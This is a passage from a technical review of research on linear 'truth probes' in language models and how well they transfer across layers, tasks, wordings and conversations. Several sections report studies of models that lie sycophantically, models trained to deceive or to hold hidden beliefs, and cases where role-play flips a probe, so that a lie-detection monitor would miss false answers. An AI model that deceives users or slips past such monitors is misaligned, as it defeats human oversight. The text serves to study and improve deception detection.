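The relative lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$ change from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 9%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had chosen in the closely related Llama 3 8B, each explained about a third. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, whose share was falling.

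Probe transfer changed across layers in the same way. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on their negations. By the middle layers it classified the negations well. The relative lengths of the two vectors predict both outcomes. If the vectors are at right angles, the shares at layer 7 imply a cosine of about −0.6 between the affirmative and negated concept directions. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in plots of Llama 2 13B, where the affirmative and negated directions started out opposite, then became orthogonal and finally aligned.

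Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth. This seems right for simple statements about cities. It also means that the finding "truth probes fail on negation" is incomplete unless it specifies the layer. Accuracy on the training task doesn't reveal the problem, since the affirmative probe was almost perfect on affirmative sentences by layer 8.

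### From statements to tasks

Azizian and colleagues had three models answer questions from seven datasets, used a language model to grade the answers, and trained logistic probes to predict which answers were correct. In their main results, which are for the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred among three datasets of factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA). Probes trained on biology questions or mathematical problems mostly failed on other tasks, and probes trained on other tasks mostly failed on biology and mathematics.

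The cosine between most pairs of probes was below 0.5. The TriviaQA and NQ probes, which transferred well to each other, had a cosine above 0.7. Azizian and colleagues also trained probes with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Most pairs of these sparse probes shared fewer than 15% of the entries they used. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found that cosines between correctness directions for science, biology and misconception questions were even lower, at most 0.31 in each of five models.

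These angles are weaker evidence about transfer than the drops in AUROC. In Zeng and Wang's word game, transfer was good despite a cosine just under 0.5. In Azizian and colleagues' own data, the cosine accounted for only 35% of the variation in transfer loss.

Further experiments tested whether more varied training would help. Probes trained on six tasks still did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. A weighted sum of six probes, one for each of the other tasks, also fell short, even with the weights fitted on labels from the seventh task. Replacing the linear probe with 16 small neural networks and a mechanism for choosing among them did not improve the results.

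But one linear probe trained on all seven tasks performed nearly as well as the seven separate probes. One set of weights can therefore serve all seven tasks, which is in tension with Azizian and colleagues' conclusion that the geometries are "irreconcilable". Adding up the weights of the separate probes worked about equally well, and they treat both results as further evidence of orthogonality because they expect overlapping directions to interfere. But overlapping directions don't always interfere, since adding up seven identical probes would give the same probe with larger weights and lose nothing.

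In either case, the failure on unseen tasks limits the practical use of probes. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to classify at most 30% of a new task's wrong answers as correct. With the default cut-off, it misclassified 34% on average, and 69% or more in a fifth of the test runs. They then chose the cut-off by conformal prediction, which uses labelled calibration examples to bound an error rate. A version designed for several tasks lowered the average to 9%, but the probe then identified only 24% of the correct answers.

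A transferred probe may also add little to methods that don't require training one. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, compared probes with a score based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when processing a new one. If a component of the model gives weight $p_j$ to token $j$, they measured the spread of its attention as $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$. This is 0 when all the weight falls on one token and 0.75 when four tokens share it equally. They averaged the spread over the model's components and over tokens, and took a higher average as a sign that the answer was wrong.

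Across five models and five datasets, this untrained score had an average AUROC of 0.736. A probe on the final layer's activations, transferred to a new domain, reached 0.739. The transferred probe was well above chance, but its labelled training data gave it almost no advantage over a fixed formula. Probes did help within the domain they were trained on.

### Counting and arithmetic

A probe can fail on a new task because even a probe trained on that task does poorly, not only because the truth direction has changed. Poulis and colleagues built factual tasks that all rely on knowing where cities are, but some take more steps to check. A probe trained on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by two city names, was almost perfect on its own task but reached only about 0.6 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached only about 0.75, so most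 of the loss would remain after refitting. In further tests, the decline began at lists of three cities.

Arithmetic showed the same pattern, with probes doing well on equations with one operation and worse with each added operation. In plots of the activations, the true and false versions of the harder statements overlapped heavily. This may be because the model has not worked out the count or the sum by the time it finishes reading, so there is no truth value for a probe to find.

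Adding an instruction can change how well truth probes transfer. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions had low cosine similarity with those from bare statements, and many probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy. But when the question was present in both training and test data, probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to simple factual statements, which they had not done without it. The question may lead the model to represent correctness in a common format. The last token may also encode the model's upcoming "yes" or "no", which the probe then detects.

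### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sides by proposing that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from directions that work in all domains to directions that work in only one. A probe trained on a single domain would then pick up a mixture of these directions, and how well it transfers would depend on the mixture.

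They tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical, such as inferences from "if A implies B"
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, where the assistant judges an action to be wrong or not wrong

In the first four domains, a user asks for a fact and the assistant replies with a true or false claim from the dataset. Logistic probes trained on layer 33 activations, averaged over the reply, had an AUROC above 0.95 within each domain and transferred well between all five. For example, a probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth.

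The probes failed on two datasets of lies. To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding an introduction in which the user claimed expertise and named an answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model abandons its original answer for the user's. For the matching honest reply, the user names the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe that detected only agreement could not tell the lies from the honest replies.

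In the other dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the reply is a true or false statement. Because the user expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues count a *true* statement as the lie. A probe that tracked literal truth would therefore have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth reached only about 0.55 on both datasets. The score on the inverted dataset suggests that they tracked neither property consistently. The probe trained on inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth. Some reversal is expected, since its training labels treat true statements as lies.

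Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did well on every one, about as well as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on individual domains fails to find it. This direction has to rank true statements above false ones in the ordinary domains and below them when the prompt asks for dishonesty, so "truth" is not quite the right name for what it tracks.

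*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 replies from models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed here too, especially when the correct and incorrect replies came from the same character. This comparison is the more reliable test because a probe can't pass it just by recognising the character.

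Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Activation probes detected lies that a prompt had asked for, and across 31 models they did better on the more capable ones. Their performance dropped sharply on the models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

### A cosine weighted by the target data

Ordinary cosines between Ying and colleagues' probes were near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs with excellent transfer. The activations have 8,192 entries, but nearly all of their variation lies along fewer than 200 directions. The ordinary cosine gives the thousands of remaining directions equal weight, although they barely affect the scores. Ying and colleagues instead use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

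$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the target context. For example, suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8. If the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01, their Mahalanobis cosine is $(1 - 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) \approx 0.83$. The probes disagree only about an entry that barely changes.

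Across all pairs of training and test datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In simulations with five kinds of data, the Mahalanobis cosine always explained at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine explained between 1% and 55%.

Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of this close fit to future work, but part of the explanation follows from the formula. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the target data, and the square roots are the standard deviations of those scores. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation $\rho$ between the scores of probe A and probe B. If B is the target's own probe and separates the classes almost perfectly, then A is right about as often as it agrees with B.

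In the ideal case, B's scores match the labels exactly, the classes are equally common and A's scores have normal scatter. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right).$$

Correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 give AUROCs of 0.50, 0.67, 0.79 and 0.97. These points lie almost on a straight line, as Ying and colleagues' measurements do.

Computing the Mahalanobis cosine requires the target's covariance, which can be estimated from unlabelled activations, and the target's own probe, which requires labels. Anyone with those labels could measure the frozen probe's AUROC directly. The Mahalanobis cosine therefore explains well why a probe transferred or failed, but it can't predict transfer to an unlabelled context. It undercuts arguments that infer separate representations of truth from low ordinary cosines, but it doesn't change the drops in AUROC that Azizian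 and colleagues measured.

### Removing what the domains share

If general and specific directions coexist, it should be possible to remove one kind and find the other. For this purpose Ying and colleagues adapted iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method fits a probe with weights $w$, removes the component of every activation along $w$,

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

and fits another probe to what remains. Each round produces a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones.

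Their version, Stratified INLP, starts by fitting probes to all domains together. The first direction had accuracies from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a scenario in which the model lies about insider trading. The next four also worked well across the domains. Ying and colleagues removed these, then removed directions that only some of the domains share, and finally fitted probes to each domain separately. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others.

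The five general directions have ordinary cosines of exactly 0 with one another, yet each decodes truth across domains. Two probes at right angles can therefore both be general truth probes. The domain-specific directions are harder to interpret because they may reflect either narrow forms of truth or quirks of the datasets. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, wrote most of the claims and their false versions, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced spurious features.

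A different method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), removes all linear information about a label while changing the activations as little as possible. For a true/false label, it makes the average activation the same for true and false statements, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth at a time and retrained probes on every domain. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance. The others stayed almost perfect on their own domain, but each now transferred to some domains and failed on others, depending on which kind of truth had been erased. This is the best evidence for directions of intermediate generality, since neither a single shared direction nor a set of fully separate ones would produce this pattern.

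### Base models and chat models

Sycophantic lies may be so far from other falsehoods partly because of the training that turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth and tested them on sycophantic lies in both versions of each model. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in their respective chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

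The comparison is sensitive to how the probes were fitted. These figures come from logistic regression with a much stronger penalty on large weights than in the main experiments, so the 0.62 is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.55. In two Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only with the stronger penalty. Even if the shift is real, it accompanies chat training and has not been shown to cause sycophancy. An AUROC of 0.74 is also weak, so the probes did not transfer well in the base models either.

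### What failed transfer and joint training can show

Two datasets can share a truth direction even when a probe transfers poorly between them. In the example with $k = 1$, a probe trained on affirmative statements gives every negated statement a score of 0, although the first entry alone separates true from false in both kinds of sentence. The training data included no examples from which the probe could learn to ignore the second entry.

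Success after joint training is also weaker evidence of a shared direction than it may seem. Let $u_1, \dots, u_k$ be the concept directions of $k$ contexts. A joint probe $w$ has to satisfy $w \cdot u_i > 0$ for every $i$. If the $u_i$ are linearly independent, some $w$ gives $w \cdot u_i = 1$ for every $i$. Ten directions with thousands of entries each are almost always linearly independent. A joint probe can therefore put the class means in the right order in every context even if all the directions are at right angles to each other.

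Such a compromise would normally reduce accuracy. For seven orthogonal concept directions of equal length, the evenly weighted joint probe has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{7} \approx 0.38$ with each. By the alignment formula, with isotropic scatter and class means $4\sigma$ apart, the error rate would rise from 2.3% to about 22%. Yet the joint probes of Ying and colleagues and of Azizian and colleagues were nearly as accurate as separate ones. This could mean that the domains share some structure, or that the probes use directions with very little scatter, which is plausible when so few directions carry most of the variation.

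A context left out of training is a harder test because the probe has not been fitted to it. Bürger and colleagues' classifier reached 93.9% accuracy on a left-out topic, but Azizian and colleagues' probes failed on a left-out task, and Ying and colleagues' probes failed on sycophancy when they left it out of training. So far the evidence supports a truth direction that is general across subjects and simple sentence forms, but not one that extends to every new task or kind of lie.

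Testing whether a model also uses a direction requires changing the activations and observing the output. Ying and colleagues added truth directions at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93, but they suggest that the model does not rely on the most general direction to recall facts. Ying and colleagues offer a further explanation, that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which these questions do not involve.

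Marks and Tegmark found much larger effects, though in a task where the model had to label statements as true or false. They added directions to the activations of statements about Spanish translations and scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels a false statement true as confidently as it does a true one. In Llama 2 13B, the difference-of-means direction from statements about cities scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for turning true into false. The logistic probe's direction from the same data scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. So a probe's accuracy on new data is a poor guide to whether the model uses the probe's direction.

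A strong effect does not prove that the direction represents truth either. Marks and Tegmark's difference of means between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same experiment, although it is a poor truth probe on many datasets. Likelihood and truth nearly coincide in those translations, so the intervention may have changed the model's representation of how plausible a statement is.

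One reason a model might learn and use a shared truth direction is that it helps predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of the text that followed. Separating true from false may also help with ordinary training text, and Ravfogel and colleagues report a matching pattern in pretrained models. But their toy setting has no sycophantic answers, which Ying and colleagues' joint direction must also distinguish from honest ones.

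## Directions that reverse during a conversation

A frozen truth probe can also fail partway through a single conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes on isolated questions and then tested them on similar questions placed after a few turns of role-play. The probes scored false answers above true ones on questions about the topic of the role-play, but still ranked the answers to unrelated questions correctly.

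### Scoring both answers to a question

Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct. They removed ambiguous cases by hand. "Yes" is therefore right as often as "no", so a probe that only recognised the word "yes" would do no better than chance. Generic questions cover basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Topic questions are specific to one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" in a conversation about whether the model is conscious.

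The main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight chat model from Google. For each question, the researchers wrote "Yes" in the model's turn and recorded the activation for that token, then did the same with "No". This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given. They trained a logistic probe on 90% of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual.

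Let $\phi(q, a)$ be the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, with $a^+$ the factual answer and $a^-$ the other one. The margin score is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big].$$

The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when the overall ranking has reversed. Because it is a sum, a few extreme questions can dominate it. For example, differences of 2, 2 and −5 give a margin of −1, although two of the three questions are still in the right order. As with AUROC, an offset cancels out of each difference, so it cannot make the margin negative.

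### Opposite day

In the opening experiment's three-turn prompt, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers. The model's scripted replies comply, giving two wrong answers, one of them that the Earth is about a million times larger than the Sun. A probe trained on questions with no preceding conversation separated factual from non-factual answers much less well after the first turn, and after the two wrong answers it ranked non-factual answers above factual ones. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, and Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern with more noise.

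Perhaps this probe had learned which answer was appropriate rather than which was true. The two usually coincide in ordinary chat because chat training rewards factual replies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* uses the term "perfect aliasing" for cases where two labels always agree, and studies it in a game where a model should tell an ally the value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. The true bit and the prescribed answer are identical in ally prompts, so training a probe for either label gives the same result. Because the labels are opposites in rival prompts, the probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1. With a Gemma 2 9B model trained to deceive rivals, a probe fitted on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival prompts, while a probe fitted on both kinds of prompt had an AUROC of 1.000. A score far below chance is therefore not evidence that the model has lost the information,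 although the prompt in this game states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy.

Whether a direction reverses can also depend on which probe the researchers fit. In the same study, two probes for Llama 3.1 8B classified ally prompts perfectly, but on the same rival prompts their AUROCs for truth were 0.080 and 0.986.

Lampinen and colleagues responded by adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, labelled according to the facts. The refitted probe must therefore use something besides the expected answer and the type of prompt. Let $e = 1$ for the answer that the prompt calls for and −1 for the other, and let $c = 1$ in ordinary prompts and −1 on opposite day. An answer is factual when $ec = 1$, but no weighted sum of $e$ and $c$ plus a constant has the same sign as $ec$ in all four cases. The additional information that the probe uses need not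 represent truth in general and may be enough only for this one game. Similarly, Ying and colleagues got good results on lies that invert the user's expectations only after including such lies in training.

### Consciousness and chakras

In the main experiments, the researchers applied the refitted probe to two conversations that Gemma had not written, replaying them as though it had. In one, from earlier published work, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

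In both cases the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for topic questions became negative. The consciousness conversation also lowered the scores of all answers somewhat, which is an offset on top of the reversal. The effect was present at every layer where the probe could read factuality reliably, starting about a third of the way through the model. (The researchers chose the probe's layer partly by its accuracy on generic questions after these conversations, which favours a stable result for those questions. But the layer-by-layer results show the same ordering of conditions throughout, so this choice probably explains little.)

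Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way as the probe's ranking. The table gives the share it answered correctly:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

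After the chakras conversation, Gemma answered every chakras question wrongly but still got 95% of the general facts right. A monitor that looks for a mismatch between a model's statements and its internal representation of truth would not have flagged the false answers, because the probe also ranked them as factual. Other generic questions were less stable than the general facts. Accuracy on identity questions, which count as generic, fell from 90% to 63.3% after a conversation in which the model claimed to be a god.

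### Changing the conversation

Replaying a script that Gemma did not write might have affected the result, so the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, with only small changes where those replies required them. The margin for topic questions reversed again.

In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. The chakras reversal was partly undone when the user announced an evaluation and the scripted model criticised its earlier replies. The margin for chakras questions then moved substantially back towards the correct answers but did not become clearly positive. Unexpectedly, this extra turn also reduced the margin for generic questions, although Gemma's accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%.

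Science-fiction stories, which the model supplies at the user's request, had much less effect than the conversations. The margin barely changed after a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, and changed more after one about a language model becoming conscious. False claims in the context are evidently not enough to cause a reversal, and it seems to matter that the model has apparently made the claims itself.

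Smaller models were less affected. Gemma 3 12B showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4B version showed little change. Size itself may be the cause, or the smallest model may make less use of a long conversation.

The researchers also tried contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without truth labels. It uses pairs of activations $x^+$ and $x^-$, here from the same question completed with "yes" and with "no", and finds a probe $p$ that minimises the average of

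$$\big[1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Out of 100 runs, the researchers kept the 70 that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly. After a long conversation, these probes often did worse than chance on topic questions, and sometimes on generic ones. Consistency between "yes" and "no" doesn't prevent a reversal, because a probe that gets every answer backwards is just as consistent.

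### Does the role change, or the representation of truth?

The probe may track the answer that suits the model's current role, which would explain why the margin swings during an argument, why self-criticism partly restores it and why fiction has little effect. Lampinen and colleagues lean towards this view. Alternatively, the conversation may change what the model represents as true. The evidence for this is that the refitted probe distinguished truth from the expected answer on opposite day but still reversed in the later conversations.

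*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence for a position between these two, that a probe measures how true a statement is given the preceding text. The researchers trained probes on statements without premises, then placed supporting or contradicting premises in front of the statements. A logistic probe on Llama 2 7B, tested on science questions, gave an average probability of truth of 0.50 with no premise, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. Instruction tuning seemed to make a model more likely to accept such premises as true, even against its own assessment.

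If this is what happens in the chakras conversation, the earlier claims act as premises. Premises should matter only if they are relevant, but Schouten and colleagues found that replacing them with random characters moved the same probe about as far as the real premises had (1.04 times the effect), and unrelated premises moved it 0.90 times as far. Training with premises present roughly halved these errors. So the movement is partly sensible inference and partly a response to the presence of more text.

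The researchers also moved the activations of affirmed premises in Llama 2 13B towards "false" along a probe's direction. Statements that followed from the premises then became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and statements that contradicted the premises became more probable. The direction therefore has some causal role in how the model uses context, at least for these short inferences.

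Lampinen and colleagues had no equivalent test at the answer token, where the answer has already been given. They steered Gemma at the token before it, along a direction that predicted a "yes" answer. With no conversation, this made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same intervention made "no" more likely, although its effect on consciousness questions did not reverse. This shows that the effect of an intervention can depend on context, but it does not establish what the original probe measures, because the intervention was at a different token.

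Playing a role does not always change a truth probe's scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B adopt characters such as Darwin and scored false claims that people of the period believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. A system prompt made the model identify as the character in every test, yet the probe's scores for these claims stayed close to those for other falsehoods. On a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1, fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised the claims' scores by only 0.05. A more intensive form of character training raised them by 0.12 and made the model defend its character's false claims 62% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% after the lighter fine-tuning.

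Unlike in the Gemma experiments, Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's turn, so the model is not asserting it. A feature that tracks "the answer I should give" could reverse on the model's own words but not on the user's statements. That cannot be the full explanation, since scoring the statements in the model's turn did not significantly change the results. Another possible explanation is that a persona prompt only describes a character, while the chakras script has the model make false claims for several turns.

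The Gemma experiments cannot distinguish between the interpretations because, outside opposite day, the probe's ranking and the model's answers change together. Asking the question may also change the role the model is playing, and the sample of conversations is small. The correct answers to consciousness questions are open to dispute, which is partly why the researchers added the chakras conversation. Refitting a probe on the chakras questions alone would not help much, since reversing the old probe's sign would already give the right ranking. A better test would be to train one probe on generic and topic questions asked after several role-plays, with answers labelled by the facts, and apply it to a new role-play. If the probe worked there, the true answers would still be recoverable while the model gave false ones.

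### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

An earlier experiment, reported in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), had a more encouraging result. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

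The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where truth and the model's output coincide, and tested them on Bob's. They measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on true labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor from one trained on Bob's erroneous labels in his prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder version, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering 75% of the gap. Probes trained on Bob's labels in his own prompts did not simply follow the model's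 output when applied to Alice's prompts either.

Results were best in the middle layers, and in later layers some probes tracked the model's output instead. But a poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain the Gemma reversals, because they appeared in both middle and late layers. The reading position is also unlikely to explain them, since Mallen and colleagues' best method also read the answer tokens.

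How the models came to give false answers may matter more. Fine-tuning made a small update to the weights that tied a fixed error to a name, and the model may still have computed the correct answer before producing Bob's. A role-play could instead change an earlier step, where the model works out what is true in the current conversation. This is speculation, as no experiment has compared the two on the same model and questions. Model size could also contribute, because the quirky models had at most 12 billion parameters. However, probes recovered more of the gap in the larger, more capable ones, which is the opposite of what the Gemma results would suggest.

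In the quirky models, CCS rarely followed the output when the name changed, though its accuracy was lower to begin with. This stability depended on uniform prompts. When Mallen and colleagues mixed different templates for Mistral 7B, the share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero.

### Instructions to deceive

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models judge statements under an honest instruction, a neutral one, or a deceptive one that told them to judge incorrectly. Models varied widely in how well they followed the deceptive instruction. On simple affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 97% under the honest instruction to 10% under the deceptive one, but Mistral 7B still answered 92% correctly.

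Linear probes predicted the model's "True" or "False" output well under all three instructions, and Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal survives and that later layers reverse the answer. The probe results give limited support for this because each instruction had its own probe, trained with the instructed output as the label. They therefore do not show whether the direction stayed the same or reversed between instructions. Testing a probe trained under one instruction on the others, without retraining it, would show this.

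They also used sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. In Llama, the average features under honest and deceptive instructions diverged most sharply around layers 10 to 16, while honest and neutral instructions gave similar averages throughout. But because each average combines true and false statements, this comparison mainly detects something like an offset between instructions, and it could look the same whether or not the truth direction had rotated. They ran no causal tests, so it is also unknown whether these features produce the false answers.

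### Why one offset cannot repair a partial reversal

Suppose that after the chakras conversation a probe gives these scores, with a cut-off at 0:

| Question | Factual answer | Non-factual answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Chakras | −2 | 2 | −4 |

Adding a vector shifts all four scores equally, so the differences remain 6 and −4 and the chakras answers stay in the wrong order. A shift of 2.5 would raise accuracy from 50% to 75%, but only by labelling both chakras answers factual. Using a separate vector for each topic or question would also fail, because the scores of both answers to a question would still shift equally.

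Reversing the sign of $w$ would correct the probe on the chakras questions but make it misclassify answers to the generic ones, so someone would first have to identify the affected questions and reverse the sign only for those. A new weight vector could in principle handle both sets, as joint probes do for several kinds of truth, but finding it would require labelled answers to both kinds of question after such a conversation.

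## Changes of wording, length, dataset and model version

Most probes will be used on reworded prompts, longer documents, new test data and updated models. The effect of these changes on performance varies widely. In the studies below, one probe performed almost as well on a new model version, while longer inputs made another miss 99% of attacks.

Besides a refitted probe, a useful comparison is a text-only classifier, which uses the words of the prompt but no activations. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may only be detecting vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes an example from Wang and colleagues, who found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing. Simple word-count classifiers matched those probes, and both failed on new data.

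### Wording and format

In one experiment from *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, researchers gave a network nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the activations of every word in one sentence. A probe then used the activation of a later token to predict which sentence they had altered. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time. The networks had random, untrained weights, so the probe could only detect the effect of the added vector as it spread through the layers.

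With a vector eight times as long as a typical activation, frozen probes identified the right sentence in 20.6–28.9% of trials on new numbered text. When the researchers removed the numbering from the same text, accuracy fell to 11.1–12.2%, about chance.

The probe seems to have relied on the numbering, but removing the labels also shortens the input. The sentences move to earlier positions, and most end up closer to the token that the probe reads. Either the missing labels or the shifted positions could have caused the drop. Replacing each label with neutral filler of the same length would separate these two explanations. Without a probe refitted on unnumbered text, it is also unclear whether the information is gone. A text-only classifier would not help here, because the text is the same whichever sentence the researchers alter.

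Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, better isolate the effect of wording. Each question describes a small world, which may contradict common sense (for example, smoking prevents lung cancer), and asks whether one thing causes another. A probe on Qwen2.5 7B reads the last token of the prompt and predicts the answer that the description supports. They wrote the same 80 questions in five versions: the original, a short one, a passive one, an indirect one and a Chinese translation.

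Probes fitted separately to each wording were at least 96% accurate at layer 16. Probes applied to a different wording without refitting averaged 67%, even though they had been trained on the same questions in different words. Their accuracy ranged from 45% to 96% and depended on the direction of transfer. A probe fitted on the original wording reached 84% on the passive version, while a probe fitted on the passive version reached only 50% on the original. The refitted scores show that the information is linearly decodable under every wording, so the transfer failures come from reusing the old weights.

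Layer 16 may simply be a bad place to read it. Ding and Zhang also fitted probes on ordinary questions from CLadder, a benchmark of causal reasoning, and applied them to CounterBench, a benchmark that uses invented words. Accuracy on two sets of CounterBench questions, called "adjacent" and "transitive", depended heavily on the layer:

| Test questions | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 | Layer 28 |
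|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.950 |
| CounterBench, adjacent | 0.650 | 0.594 | 0.506 | 0.769 | 0.844 | 0.725 |
| CounterBench, transitive | 0.700 | 0.575 | 0.606 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.850 |

Accuracy on CLadder does not reveal this problem, since it is highest at layer 16, where transfer to the adjacent questions is at chance. At layer 24, its best layer for transfer, the frozen probe reached 0.844 and 0.913, compared with 0.981 and 0.988 for probes refitted on CounterBench. The frozen probe's scores are somewhat optimistic because, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge, they chose layer 24 after seeing the transfer results.

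They suggest that the middle layers still mix causal direction with the particular things in the story, and that deeper layers separate the two. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that the invented words shifted all the activations enough to put most of them on one side of the fixed cut-off used to measure accuracy. AUROC would have shown whether the ranking survived. Repeating the paraphrase test at layer 24 would also help, since the poor transfer between wordings may also result from probing too early a layer.

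It is also unclear how much of the successful transfer depends on causal direction. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels are partly confounded with question format. A text-only classifier that uses word order could test whether the two benchmarks share a format cue.

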